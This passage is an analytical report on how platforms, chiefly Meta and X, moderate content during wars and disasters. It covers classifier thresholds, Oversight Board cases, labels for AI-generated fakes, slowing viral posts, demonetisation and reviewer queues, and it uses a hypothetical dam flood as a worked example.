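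On 13 October, Meta announced that it was also lowering the threshold at which it stopped recommending posts that might break its rules or came close to doing so.

| Measure | What happened to the post | Where it applied | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding comments | Other users no longer saw the comment | Parts of the Middle East, then a lower threshold for the Palestinian territories | 80%, then 40%, then 25% |
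| Automatic removal under four policies | Meta took the post down | Posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages | Not published |
| Limits on recommendations | The post stayed up, but Meta didn't recommend it | Instagram and Facebook | Not published |

If the scores were calibrated, the threshold formula implies that wrongly hiding a comment was treated as four times as bad as wrongly showing one at the 80% threshold, two-thirds as bad at 40%, and a third as bad at 25%. The full cut therefore changed the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of twelve. After the last step, a wrongly hidden comment from the Palestinian territories counted half as much, relative to a missed violation, as one from the rest of the affected region.

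Meta could defend a twelvefold change by arguing that a hateful comment does twelve times as much harm during a war. But hiding a legitimate comment probably does more harm during a war too. If that harm doubles, the harm from a hateful comment has to grow 24-fold to justify the same threshold. Meta could also argue that the scores were miscalibrated and too low for hateful comments from the region. It would need error rates for each language to show this, and according to Human Rights Watch, it doesn't publish error rates for its automated systems.

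Some of the measures loosened restrictions, while others tightened them. In *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*, Sissons (2024) confirms on Meta's behalf that the company adjusted its confidence thresholds, blocked certain hashtags from search and changed how comments appeared. Sissons adds that Meta temporarily loosened its automated anti-spam limits on how fast people can post, because legitimate users were posting much more. The letter also admits that temporary measures can end up "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content".

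Meta described the lower removal thresholds as temporary, but they were still in force on 11 December 2023, nine weeks after the attack. The company ended its temporary product changes during 2024, but it is unclear whether these included the thresholds or exactly when each threshold went back up.

### The Al-Shifa Hospital video

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video that seemed to show the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. People, including children, lay injured or lifeless on the ground. One child had a severe head wound. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights and news organisations.

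Meta's software removed the video under the rule on graphic content, which forbade showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal, again without human review, because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rule.

People at Meta reviewed the video only after the Oversight Board had selected the case. They couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, and concluded that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was trying to raise awareness. Meta restored the video with a warning screen, for adults only. It also helped to spread the correction through a matching bank, the same technology that spreads errors, by adding the video with an instruction to treat identical copies the same way.

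There is little evidence that the lower threshold caused the removal, though critics often cite the case as an example of its effects. The Oversight Board says only that the lower threshold "may have" made things worse. If the score really was high, the software might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The case is stronger evidence of two other faults. Meta used the same classifier to assess the post and then the appeal, so the user got no independent review. Its systems also apparently had no way to put a warning screen on a graphic video whose caption condemned the violence, so raising the threshold would have left the video up without a warning.

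Meta also excluded the restored video from recommendations. The Board objected because the video was already limited to adults and the public interest in it was very high. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not a general preference for removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. It noted that such removals can even keep safety information from people in the war zone.

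### The hostage video

The second decision, the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023), concerns a video that a Facebook user posted about a week after the attack. It showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of 7 October. Meta had put the footage in a matching bank, so the software removed the post automatically, and thresholds had nothing to do with it.

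The removal followed Meta's rules at the time, which banned footage showing visible victims at the moment of a designated attack, even if the user shared it to condemn the attack. Meta wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and to stop people from using the videos to celebrate Hamas. The Board agreed with this policy for the first days, when there were fears that videos of executions might follow.

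Meta's policy then lagged behind events. Within a week of the attack, families were sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the woman's family had used this one. Others were denying that the atrocities had taken place. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow the footage behind a warning screen when people shared it to condemn the attack, report on it or call for the hostages' release. At first, the exception covered only accounts on its "cross-check" list, which guarantees extra human review, because Meta wasn't sure it had enough reviewers for everyone. It extended the exception to all users on 16 November, but only for new posts, and didn't announce it until 5 December.

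After the Board chose the case, Meta restored this post too, with a warning screen and without recommendations. The Board again objected to the limit on recommendations. It found that introducing the change in stages was reasonable in principle, because Meta could test it on a smaller scale, but that the process was much too slow. It also criticized the use of the cross-check list, which gave some users more permissive rules than others.

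In both decisions, the Board discussed Meta's practice of withholding strikes when a matching bank removed a video automatically. This kept people from losing their accounts over several posts about the war. The Board welcomed it as a way to make strict rules more proportionate. But in the Al-Shifa case it pointed out that withholding strikes does not restore the removed post for the people who would have seen it.

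### What 1,050 cases can show

Two decisions are too few to establish how common such errors were. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases from October and November 2023, the largest published collection. The organisation posted requests for evidence in English, Arabic and Hebrew on its social media accounts, asking for screenshots, dates and any notice from the platform. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. It excluded reports that had too little evidence, were unrelated to Israel or Palestine, or concerned posts it couldn't confirm were peaceful.

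In 1,049 of the cases, Meta had restricted content in support of Palestine, and the remaining case concerned content in support of Israel. Human Rights Watch warns that this split doesn't necessarily reflect the overall distribution, so it isn't a reliable measure of bias. People who follow a human rights organisation, or hear of its appeal from friends, aren't a random sample of users. Nobody knows how many comparable posts stayed up, and the research didn't cover posts that Meta wrongly left up. The cases therefore can't give an error rate for either side.

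The removals also reveal little about the effect of the lower thresholds, because many of them must have had another cause. The posts came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, whereas the lower thresholds applied only to posts from Israel and Gaza. Meta most often cited its ban on spam, which isn't among the four policies with lower thresholds.

The collection is much better evidence about the kinds of error Meta made. Meta removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam in hundreds of cases. Under its nudity rule, it removed several users' copies of a picture of a dead father holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed. Another user posted an image of a dead child and commented that Israel had bombed the "Baptist Hospital", another name for al-Ahli, and killed over 500. That claim was unverified and probably wrong about who was responsible, but Meta removed the post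 for inciting violence, which the post didn't do. In over 300 cases, users provided evidence that they had no working way to appeal, so a count of successful appeals would miss these errors.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the censorship was "systemic and global". The same mistakes recurred in many countries, which supports this conclusion if "systemic" means that the mistakes came from the design of the rules and software. But we can't infer from this recurrence what share of posts about Palestine was affected.

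### Arabic and Hebrew in 2021

BSR had access to Meta's internal data, which Human Rights Watch lacked. Its review covers the violence of May 2021. The Oversight Board had asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias.

The review found more mistaken removals per user in Arabic, and more failures to remove violating posts in Hebrew. It attributed much of the difference to tools and staff. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because they were trained on decisions by reviewers who didn't always understand it. On peak days, there were up to ten times as many cases as usual.

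When Meta wrongly removed posts, the users also received "false" strikes, which reduced the visibility of their accounts and stayed in place unless they appealed. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but it did find several instances of unintentional bias, where policies that looked neutral affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

The review notes that its comparison between the languages adjusts for the number of speakers but not for how often posts in each language broke the rules, because no data on that existed. If violations were more common in one language, even a perfectly accurate system would remove more posts in it. This problem affects the overall numbers of removals more than the finding about mistaken ones, and it doesn't affect the finding that there was no Hebrew classifier.

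In its reply, Meta (2022) committed to ten of the 21 recommendations and to parts of four others. It was still assessing six and declined one, a proposal to fund research on counterterrorism law. It added that publishing the reply didn't mean it agreed with the findings. A year later, just before the war, Meta (2023) listed the Hebrew classifier as complete and said it was still developing a way to send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. Access Now says the Hebrew classifier was reportedly not in operation that October. In a letter of August 2024, Sissons says Meta has classifiers for both languages.

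A single threshold can have very different effects in two languages if the same score corresponds to a different chance of a violation in each. Suppose that posts scored 0.25 break the rule 40% of the time in one language but only 10% of the time in another. Removing those posts would take down 1.5 legitimate posts for each violating one in the first language, and nine in the second. Meta applied its lower removal thresholds to all languages, a year after an independent review had warned that the company's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinians.

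BSR also advised Meta to set up a team or procedure to measure both kinds of error systematically during a crisis. Meta replied that it already does this. If so, it should have figures on what happened after it lowered the thresholds, and publishing them would provide better evidence than individual cases can.

### One cartoon and 215 appeals

Thresholds don't protect against an error in a matching bank, because the software only looks for copies and doesn't estimate whether a post breaks a rule. For example, a reviewer mistakenly added the Colombian cartoon of police violence to a bank for criminal organisations, although Meta says that two reviewers normally have to agree on such an entry. The software then checked old posts as well as new ones against the bank, and in January 2022 it removed a copy that had been online for 16 months and had three views.

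Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals (98%) succeeded. The true error rate was probably higher, since every removal involved the same harmless cartoon and Meta eventually reversed them all. Rejecting the other five appeals also looks like a mistake. Meta barred the Oversight Board from disclosing the total number of removals, so outsiders cannot tell how many people never appealed.

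The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank, and it stayed there until the Board raised the case. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* later described pipelines for flagging suspect entries for another review, as well as early tests of a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals.

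A simple rule would have worked sooner. A platform could automatically suspend any entry if at least eight of its first ten appeals succeed. Even if reviewers wrongly grant one appeal in ten, a correct entry would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being suspended, provided the reviewers decide independently. The cartoon would almost certainly have been suspended after its first ten appeals. Such a rule would be worth adopting before changing any threshold in a war, when staff add entries in a hurry and users share the same few videos thousands of times.

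### Wildfire warnings taken for spam

The same kind of mistake happens during disasters, even when there is no political dispute. One Sunday in 2024, a fire broke out near an apartment complex in Clearlake, a remote town in northern California. Lauri Hutchinson, a fire safety coordinator across the lake, posted what she knew on the local fire safety council's Facebook page and kept adding updates about evacuations. Then a retired sheriff's deputy asked why she had deleted the post. She hadn't deleted it, but it had disappeared along with all her updates.

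The Washington Post collected more than 40 examples of Facebook removing posts about emergencies during at least 20 fires since June 2024 and during Hurricane Debby (Sacks, 2024, *Facebook Is Blocking Emergency Warnings As Wildfires Roar Through West*). The posts came from fire and sheriff's departments, news stations, volunteers and charities in several states. Facebook had wrongly marked emergency posts as spam before, but disaster groups said something had changed in June. Meta told the newspaper it was "investigating this issue", according to TipRanks' *Facebook blocked emergency warnings during wildfires, Washington Post reports*.

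Like the cases from Human Rights Watch, the examples show that the errors happened, but not how often. They also don't show why, and there is no evidence that Meta had deliberately lowered a threshold. One plausible explanation is that good emergency information resembles spam. A fire department may post twenty updates in an afternoon, many with the same link and nearly the same wording, and hundreds of people may copy them into local groups.

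If that is what happened, the remedy is to loosen limits on rapid posting, as Meta did in October 2023. Crisis settings shouldn't lower every threshold at once. In the invented flood, the platform might lower its threshold for incitement against supposed looters while raising the one for spam, so that the fire brigade can post a new water level every ten minutes.

### How to lower a threshold more safely

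Before it changes a threshold, a platform can check what the posts between the old and new values really contain. Reviewers who read the language judge a random sample of them, while the posts stay under the old settings. If each post takes a minute, ten people can judge 200 posts in twenty minutes. In the invented flood, a sample for the rule on incitement might give these results:

| Score | Posts checked | Posts that break the rule | Share |
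|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65–0.80 | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| 0.50–0.65 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.40–0.50 | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 0.25–0.40 | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The scores are too high throughout. If the platform considers the two errors equally bad, it should remove posts only where more than half break the rule, so it could lower the threshold to 0.65 but no further. The overall share, about a third, would have hidden this difference. With 50 posts, the 58% could easily be off by 14 percentage points, so the platform should check more posts in the top group before it acts. It should also repeat the exercise every day or so, since the mix of posts will change again.

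If the result supports lowering the threshold, the platform can first lower it for a random tenth of the relevant posts and have people check some of the extra removals. This keeps the advantage the Oversight Board saw in Meta's staged exception for hostage videos, without favouring accounts on a private list.

Platforms should lower removal thresholds only where they have to. Meta limited its lower thresholds to posts from Israel and Gaza, but applied them under four policies and in every language. The case for lowering a threshold is strongest for incitement, because a missed post can lead to an attack within hours. It is much weaker for graphic content, where a warning screen is often enough. Each language needs its own sample of posts to test the threshold. If a platform has no competent reviewers for a language, it should keep the old threshold, because it can't tell whether a lower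 one works.

Finally, the platform should exempt documentation of abuses from the lower threshold when it can recognise it. The Al-Shifa video's caption condemned the attack, appeared in two languages, and tagged human rights and news organisations. None of these clues proves good intentions, and people who enjoy such footage would soon learn to add a similar caption. An exempt post could therefore still be removed, but only under the old threshold and after a person has reviewed it, since it may also be evidence of a crime. Many videos from a war zone will have no caption, leaving the software with only the graphic footage to assess.

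## Choosing labels, warning screens or reduced reach instead of removal

A warning screen would have kept the Al-Shifa video online for people who wanted to see it. Platforms have several other measures that leave a post up but change what viewers learn about it, how quickly it spreads or how much its author earns. For the invented dam video, they compare roughly like this:

| Measure | What viewers notice | Time to apply | Can the platform undo it? | Cost if the dam is failing |
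|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A line of text on the post | Seconds for software; hours or days if specialists must decide | Yes, except for people who read it and went to bed | Some people doubt a true warning |
| Warning screen | They have to click before the video plays | Seconds | Yes | Some people never click |
| Sharing prompt | A message appears when they try to share | Seconds | Yes, but some abandoned shares won't happen later | Fewer neighbours hear about the danger |
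| Reduced reach | Usually nothing | Seconds | Only in part, because a late warning is worth less | Many people never see the warning |
| Loss of income | Nothing | Can wait for days | Fully, if the platform has only held the money back | Almost nothing |

A warning screen suits the Al-Shifa video because seeing the injured can be distressing, but it is unsuitable for the dam video because it would hide the towers and access road that a local person might recognise.

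### The fake video of Haifa

A platform can have a suitable label and not use it, as when Meta left the fake Haifa video unlabelled in June 2025.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and Iran then fired hundreds of missiles at Israeli cities. On 15 June, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The clip lasted 23 seconds, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025). The page claimed to be a news source, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. AFP identified a very similar video from TikTok as AI-generated. Unrealistic white birds flew through the picture and several commenters called it a fake, but it got more than 700,000 views.

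The Oversight Board's ruling describes five ways in which the video could have received a label or a review. None of them worked:

| Route | What happened |
|---|---|
| User reports | Six users filed nine reports, but Meta's software didn't prioritise the video for human review |
| Fact-checkers | A misinformation classifier sent them the video the same day, but they never rated it |
| AFP's finding about the similar video | Meta extends ratings only to identical and near-identical posts, and the added text may have made this one too different |
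| "AI Info" label | Meta could apply it automatically only to still images; for a video, the user had to disclose the use of AI |
| "High Risk AI" label | Only Meta's in-house policy teams could apply it, and nobody sent them the video |

The fact-checkers' lack of response was not unusual, because Meta flags more possible misinformation than they can review. The crisis protocol was active for both Israel and Iran, but it did not change any automated settings.

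Meta's policy teams examined the video only after the Board had selected the case, which Meta announced that November. They decided against removing it because it was unlikely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and they concluded that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The second argument is weak because Meta caused the delay, and the Board found several versions of the video still circulating unlabeled on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post.

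In March 2026, the Board agreed that the video should stay up but overturned the decision to leave it unlabelled. It saw no sign that such fakes were causing violence between communities in Israel, or that this one would influence the government's response, so a label was enough to meet the human rights test. The Board also took into account that the page posed as a news outlet, that civilians needed reliable information during the attacks, and that people can make money from wartime fakes. It criticised Meta for treating the lack of a warning from its partners as evidence that the video was harmless.

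The label would probably have helped some viewers. The user who appealed to the Board complained about "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was fake, even though commenters had pointed this out. But a High Risk AI label only triggers a pop-up when someone tries to share the post, and doesn't reduce the post's reach.

Some Board members also wanted Meta to reduce the video's reach, which would have happened under Meta's own rules if an outside fact-checker had rated it "false". The same fake could therefore reach a large or a small audience depending on whether Meta's staff or a fact-checker reviewed it first. Basing the decision about reach on the likely harm would be more consistent.

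### What Meta did with the recommendations

The Board made seven recommendations. It can overrule Meta on a single post, but as WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, points out, Meta is free to reject its advice on policy. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists the company's replies of 8 May 2026:

| Recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Look for dangerous misinformation in a crisis without depending on outside partners | Already does this |
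| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI use | Assessing feasibility |
| Show users provenance data wherever it exists | Accepted in part |
| Invest in better detection of AI-generated audio, video and images | Accepted in part |
| Add provenance data and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Accepted in part |
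| Apply High Risk and High Risk AI labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |

The last recommendation would have helped most with the Haifa video, because it would give software and ordinary reviewers a clearer way to pass such posts to the teams that apply the label. Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta has kept a few earlier recommendations under assessment for more than two years.

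Meta says it already looks for dangerous misinformation and cites its "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims", which it prepares with outside experts before critical events. Mansour calls this a partial step because it works only for crises that Meta can predict. It could work well for a flood, because a platform can easily foresee before the rainy season that someone will claim a dam has burst, and can agree with the dam's operator on whom to call. Preparing for a false name for the Southport attacker would have been much harder.

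In September 2026 the Board again pressed Meta, calling its rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asking it to prioritise AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*). Meta's High Risk labels require a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, proposes lowering the bar to a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. This would have made it easier to label the Haifa video, but it would also put more labels on posts that turn out to be true. Whether the change would be worthwhile depends on how labels affect readers.

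### What labels do to belief and sharing

A process label describes how someone made a picture, for example "AI-generated", while a harm label warns that the post may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews experiments on both, including work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who found that either kind reduced belief in misleading posts. Process labels alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and harm labels were better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. The engagement and sharing results are based on stated intentions, and people may act differently when a relative sends them a frightening video.

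Labels can also mislead. In experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk also reviews, labels on AI-generated images had three effects:

- People believed false claims less when a labelled AI image illustrated them.
- They also believed true claims less when a labelled AI image illustrated them.
- They became more receptive to false claims illustrated with images that humans had made.

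The last effect is especially worrying in a crisis, because so much misleading footage is real video from another place or year. If a platform reliably labelled synthetic videos of floods, an old video of a different dam would have no label and might look more trustworthy as a result. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem. Marking some false headlines as disputed made people more likely to believe the false headlines left unmarked.

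Platforms also leave much AI-generated content unlabelled. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded files that carried standard signals of AI origin, and only 61% received a label. Labels appeared on 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the sample.

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 clips about the invented flood are synthetic, and that the platform labels 33% of these and no real ones. The 934 unlabelled clips then include 134 synthetic ones. A viewer who assumes that every unlabelled clip is real will be wrong about 14% of them, compared with 20% if the platform labelled nothing.

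Disclosing AI use may also hurt honest users. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. If the person who filmed the dam says they used an AI tool to brighten the picture, some neighbours may dismiss the warning. Someone who fabricated the whole scene and says nothing avoids that distrust, at least until somebody detects the fake.

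More detail could help viewers distinguish between the two. LeeYouk built a feed in which people who post images can state which parts AI changed and why. Fifteen viewers used it to assess nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They consulted the explanations, but when they liked one, they did not consistently trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, because an honest account of how someone edited a picture doesn't establish what happened. The study is too small to predict how millions of people would behave, and few people posting during a flood would stop to fill in a form about their edits.

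None of these experiments tested a label saying that nobody knows yet, which is what the dam video needs. People might read "unconfirmed" as a neutral statement or as a polite way of saying "false". The earlier comparison therefore relies on guesses about how labels affect people. Before the rainy season, a platform could test the wording by showing volunteers labeled warnings, some true and some false, and asking whether they would leave home.

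Until the facts are known, the safest wording specifies what is unconfirmed. "Unverified video" could mean that the place, the date or the state of the dam is in doubt. A better label would be: "Nobody has yet confirmed that the dam is failing. A flood warning is in force for the valley." This informs people of the known danger without implying that the dam is either failing or safe. The platform should add the time of the last check, because a label from 9:30 may be badly out of date by 11:00.

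### Labels on synthetic disaster videos

Even an accurate AI label may not satisfy everyone. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, in south-west China, that was labelled as AI-generated. Chinese state media reported that the authorities detained the publisher anyway. The detention alone doesn't show whether the label failed; we would also need to know how many people believed the video and whether the copies they saw still had the label.

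Copies of a post often lose its label. Mohamed describes footage from Sudan that began with a declaration that it was AI-generated, but people and national television later shared it as authentic. A label that exists only in a platform's interface disappears when somebody downloads the video or records the screen. One content creator whom LeeYouk interviewed suggested putting a large, faint watermark across AI-generated pictures of war. Such a mark would survive most copying, but a platform should put it only on material it knows to be synthetic. If it stamped "unconfirmed" across a real video of the dam, the word would stay on copies after engineers had confirmed the breach.

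An AI label can also give a false impression of the event. During the June 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, but the Oversight Board notes that Israel did attack the prison. A label that said only "AI-generated" could have led people to conclude that the attack never happened. In such a case, the label also needs to say that the attack is confirmed.

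Some companies can act earlier, at the tool that makes the pictures. In July 2026, Google launched an experimental image generation tool in Google Earth and withdrew it within a day. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, journalists who tried it showed that fake scenes could spread from a familiar map service. Such fakes would be dangerous in a flood, because people use maps to choose which road to take. Withdrawing a tool stops it from producing new pictures but doesn't remove the ones people have already saved.

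### Slowing down a fast-spreading post

A platform can apply prompts and temporary limits before anyone knows whether a post is true, because it can base them on how fast the post is spreading. Their effect depends on how sharing builds up over time.

Suppose 1,000 people see the invented dam video, and every 100 viewers bring in another 150 through shares and recommendations. Suppose also that a sharing prompt reduces the number of new viewers in each round by 20%, and a limit on recommendations reduces it by 25%. After ten rounds, the totals are:

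| Measure | New viewers per 100 viewers | Total viewers after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 171,000 |
| Sharing prompt | 120 | 32,000 |
| Fewer recommendations | 112.5 | 21,000 |
| Both | 90 | 7,000 |

With either measure alone, the audience keeps growing from round to round, but with both, each round is smaller than the last and the video dies out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a similar case in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (2022). They fitted a model inspired by infectious disease to 10.5 million tweets from the time of the 2020 US election, and found that common measures were unlikely to work well in isolation but could reduce misinformation substantially when combined. That result is now mostly of historical interest, since it describes an older Twitter and an election rather than a feed full of AI-generated video.

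The table leaves out many factors, including that a post eventually runs out of new people to reach and that frightened people may ignore a prompt. The measures also slow a true warning as much as a false one, so if the dam is failing, 164,000 fewer people hear about it.

A short limit is easier to defend than a permanent one because it mainly delays the spread. If each round takes 20 minutes and the platform lifts both measures after an hour, the video then spreads as fast as it would have at the start, but about 75 minutes behind. That may be enough time to reach the dam's operator. But people in the valley may need those 75 minutes to get out, so the platform should exempt viewers there and slow the video only elsewhere.

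Outside the United States, Meta temporarily reduces the reach of some posts that may contain misinformation. Some of its systems only send a post to fact-checkers, while others also reduce the post's reach until fact-checkers have reviewed it. According to the Oversight Board, whether Meta reduces a post's reach depends on which system flagged it and on factors such as country and language.

Such a limit can go wrong if the review never happens. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* covers an earlier case, a video that paired protest footage with chants in support of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte. Meta's software flagged the video, showed it less to users outside the United States and queued it for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because there were too many posts. The limit was fair in this case because the video was misleading,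 but a true post could wait in the same queue until nobody cared about it any more. A temporary limit should therefore end automatically, say after an hour, unless a person reviews the post and gives a reason to extend it.

Platforms can also use prompts to warn people about posts when they aren't confident enough to remove them. In another case, the Board recommended that Meta show a notice to people who engage with posts that its software flags as possible job fraud, but with too little confidence for removal. Meta agreed in March 2026 to do this in part. The same approach would work for a flood. Anyone about to share the dam video could see a notice that nobody has confirmed it, along with the phone number for the emergency services.

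A prompt could produce evidence. When someone uploads a video that appears to show a dam failing, the platform could ask, "Did you film this yourself, and when?" Some people would lie, but others would say, for example, that a cousin had sent it, and a reviewer could then try to trace the video through the cousin.

### Taking away the money

Some people post wartime fakes because platforms pay for views. The page behind the Haifa video, for example, could earn money through Meta's Stars programme. Withholding payment leaves the post fully visible, so it does the least damage if the post turns out to be true.

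Since 3 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, X has suspended payments for 90 days to creators who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they are AI-generated. Creators who do it again lose their payments permanently. The rule first applied to Creator Revenue Sharing, which has since closed. Its last earnings accrued on 7 September, according to Pavithran's timetable in *New rules revealed*. The rule remains in the scheme that replaced it, X's *Original Content Rewards Program*.

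According to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*, X looks for violations of the rule through community notes or metadata from AI tools. A fake without metadata may therefore earn money until raters agree on a note. The Times of Israel's *X to crack down on AI-generated war footage* points out that the rule doesn't cover AI photographs and that most users face no penalty because they don't earn money on X. The rule also doesn't cover disasters, so someone who fabricated the dam video wouldn't face the 90-day suspension, though X has a broader rule against paying for misleading content.

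Early reports suggest the measure had little effect. *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (Arab News, 2026) describes AI-made videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies that were still circulating on X two weeks after the announcement. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told AFP that the feeds he monitors were "still flooded" with this content. He pointed to one AI clip, posted by an account eligible for payment, that had drawn more views than X's announcement of the crackdown. X didn't answer when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying.

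We can't estimate from one researcher's feeds how many fakes there would have been without the rule. But its effect is likely to be limited, because a government that spreads fakes to exaggerate its victories doesn't need a share of the advertising income, and a creator who loses that income still keeps the views and followers.

Other payment rules don't depend on whether a video is true. X no longer pays people for re-uploading videos they downloaded from elsewhere, unless they made the videos themselves. This would exclude much recycled war footage from payment, regardless of its caption. YouTube doesn't pay for repetitive or mass-produced videos, a rule it clarified in July 2025. In a crisis, both rules would also deny payment to a volunteer who reposts official evacuation videos, but that is a small loss compared with hiding the videos.

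Platforms could make better use of the delay before they pay creators. X pays every two weeks, and many of the facts will be known by then. It could hold the income from every fast-spreading crisis video, then release it for the real ones and cancel it for the fakes. If creators knew this in advance, they would have less financial reason to fabricate disasters, and honest witnesses would still be paid, though later.

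### Acting on accounts instead of claims

A platform can also assess how an account behaves instead of whether its posts are true. Meta eventually did this with the Haifa page. After the Oversight Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and permanently disabled three administrators' accounts. One had misrepresented its identity, another belonged to the same person or organisation as a disabled account, and the third had artificially inflated engagement. The page and the video disappeared too. Meta could have established all this about the accounts without knowing anything about the buildings in Haifa, and the Board argued that acting earlier on these violations could have prevented the harm.

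In March 2026, X found one person running 31 hacked and renamed accounts that posted AI war videos, according to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*. X didn't need to check the videos to know that this person shouldn't control the accounts, because they were stolen.

This approach works best against deception that leaves traces in account records, such as stolen logins or a network of accounts that all change their names on the same day. It does nothing about a sincere user who shares an old flood video believing it is new. It also fails with official accounts, such as that of the Israeli minister who shared the prison video under his own name.

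Visible signs of status are poor evidence that an account is reliable. Tuquero (2025), in *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*, found that many of the false images came from X accounts with blue check marks. These used to indicate a verified identity, but anyone can now buy one. A platform that trusted the check mark would favour people who spread fakes for profit and can easily afford the fee.

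Anonymity is an even worse signal, because witnesses often have good reasons for it. Someone filming soldiers from a window during a war, for example, may withhold their name and photograph for safety. Suppose 1,000 accounts post about the invented flood, and 50 of them spread fakes for money. Suppose also that 30 of those 50 are new and anonymous, but only 95 of the other 950 are. A rule restricting new, anonymous accounts would still affect mostly genuine ones (95 of 125, or 76%), possibly including the farmer who lives closest to the dam.

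Behaviour that looks clearly abusive can be innocent, as when Facebook mistook wildfire warnings for spam. A family may run several accounts from one phone after their other phones lose power. During an emergency, a platform should therefore disable accounts automatically only on strong evidence, such as a stolen login, and have a person check weaker signs first. Disabling an account also removes all its other posts, including any genuine footage, so the platform should keep a copy for investigators.

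A witness whose account looks suspicious needs a way to show that the footage is genuine. The platform could invite the farmer to send the original file privately, or to film the dam again from the same spot while a reviewer watches, if it is safe to stay there. It shouldn't require this to leave the post up. In a war zone, a record of who filmed what and from where could get the witness arrested, so the reviewer should delete the location as soon as the check is done.

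## Sending posts to human reviewers when the queue is overloaded

Most of the safeguards above require someone to judge a sample before a threshold changes, check a slowed post before its hour is up, or look at the farmer's original file. Reviewers are scarce even when there is no crisis. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when the platform had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

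### Two thresholds and a surge

Platforms commonly use two thresholds to decide which posts go to human reviewers. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps posts that score below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers. With thresholds at 0.8 and 0.3, a post scored 0.55 goes to a reviewer. This makes sense on an ordinary day, because reviewers are most likely to change decisions that the software makes with low confidence.

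The thresholds determine which posts join the queue, but not how many. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 posts an hour, but from nine in the evening of the invented flood, 300 an hour score between the thresholds. By three in the morning, 1,800 posts have joined the queue, reviewers have dealt with 600, and 1,200 are waiting. If reviewers take them in order, a warning posted then waits twelve hours for a decision.

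The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals drop to 80 an hour afterward, reviewers reduce the queue by only 20 posts an hour and need 60 hours to clear it. Reviewing the newest posts first would help some of them, but during the surge 200 of every 300 would still get no review, and the platform has to choose which ones. It could move the thresholds closer together until only 100 posts an hour fall between them, but the new thresholds would be wrong again as soon as the surge grew or the night shift went home.

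Another weakness, which Lykouris and Weng point out, is that the rule ignores how much harm a mistake would do. If a false evacuation order does 10 units of harm per view, a post with a 20% chance of being one does 2 units per view on average if left up, yet it falls below the lower threshold. An insult with a 50% chance of breaking the rules goes to a reviewer, although a wrong decision about it might do only half a unit of harm.

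### How BACID chooses what people review

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, BACID (short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay), takes both the cost of a mistake and the length of the queue into account. It sorts posts into types and divides time into short periods, with at most one new post in each. It then works like this:

1. The software makes a provisional decision. It keeps the post or removes it, whichever has the lower expected loss for posts of that type.
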